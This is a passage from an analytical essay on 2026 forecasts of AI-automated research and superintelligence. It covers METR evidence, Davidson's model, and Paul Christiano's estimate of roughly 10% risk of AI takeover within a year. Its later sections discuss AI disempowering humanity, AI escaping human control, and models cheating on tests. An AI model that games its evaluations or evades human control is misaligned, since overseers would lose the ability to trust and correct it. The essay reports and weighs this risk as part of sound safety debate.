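The first stage moved most because Anthropic seemed to gain a lot of labour from about two years' worth of progress on the index. Davidson would have expected such a gain to need much more progress.

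The second stage depends on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments wastes the extra labour. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps. But Davidson finds it plausible that computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers might need bigger training runs to discover or use them. METR had seen no sign of serious bottlenecks in the coming year, but it was not confident, and Anthropic had redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

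The evidence for the third stage comes from the part of the speed-up that AI did not cause. If progress got faster for other reasons, a given amount of research may produce more than Davidson had assumed. So anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should find the third stage more plausible, unless Anthropic had also hired faster or expanded its experiments. Tadepalli suspects that it expanded its experiments.

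Davidson concludes that acceleration is now more likely but "could still go either way". He says he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. He also notes that AI progress would become much faster once AI automated the research, even without a runaway loop.

#### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli has another objection that would hold even if METR were entirely right. METR's report gives evidence about whether AI can automate AI research, but not about how soon a SAR would lead to TED-AI. Many people with long timelines expect the main delay there. They argue that AI would still have to collect data in other fields, where results may be slow to arrive and hard to judge. Tadepalli finds this plausible but has not studied it closely.

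This seems right, and it makes the group's forecast for TED-AI weaker than its forecast for SAR. The step from research ability to general ability was already a weak point of the December model, and METR's report didn't strengthen it. But Tadepalli overstates the group's position by calling it a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. TED-AI is a lower bar than superintelligence in the group's terms, and 35% to 65% is around an even chance.

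Kokotajlo answered on Patel's podcast that he expected present weaknesses, such as AI's need for so much data, to "melt away relatively quickly" once automated research sped up, leaving AI that could learn flexibly from any kind of experience. If AI needed far less data, collecting it would be less of an obstacle. But the two sides also disagree about whether AI research can quickly produce AI that learns so efficiently.

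The other guest on Patel's podcast was Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at 10% to 20% over the next three years, whereas Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot. Both thought that even Erdil's lower probability justified a serious plan, though Erdil thought it was too early to pause.

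Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls spending the previous year and a half arguing that AI's inability to learn properly on the job limited its usefulness.

Mowshowitz (2026) also thought the group had gone slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He would still be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to a SAR had appeared by the end of 2028. He considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027. He advises making plans that work whether the decisive events come in 2027 or later.

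### Christiano's estimate of takeover risk

Unlike the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano gave a probability of a takeover within a stated period. He led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, and later headed safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He joined OpenAI's board in 2026 but gave the probability in a personal capacity.

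On 16 November, Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) asked Christiano about the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within 6 to 12 months. Christiano answered that over the next year it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed, without precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

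If only a superintelligence could take over, a one-third chance of one arriving and a more than 10% chance of a takeover imply that he sees an over 30% chance of a takeover within the year if superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. That figure has no one-year limit, so it can be higher without contradicting the others.

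Christiano's argument for acting early depends on security. Once companies have a very powerful AI, he expects slowing down to be risky, because someone may steal the AI or the methods for making it while they wait. He also doubts that companies or governments would notice in time if things were going wrong. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying of this algorithm work, "I think they should stop that right now".

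He thinks AI could become dangerous without years of practice in the outside world. According to Patel's summary, he argued that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that humans would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it. This partly answers people who expect a long delay between automated research and general superintelligence. An AI that was good enough at the skills a takeover requires might not need to surpass experts in every field.

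Patel also asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Slower growth is slight evidence against the early dates, because one of the three methods behind the August forecast used revenue. It is weaker evidence about the unreleased models in METR's data, which don't directly generate revenue.

Christiano expected better grading of AI's work and fixes for cheating on tests to help with alignment for the next few generations of models. He did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves during the intelligence explosion.
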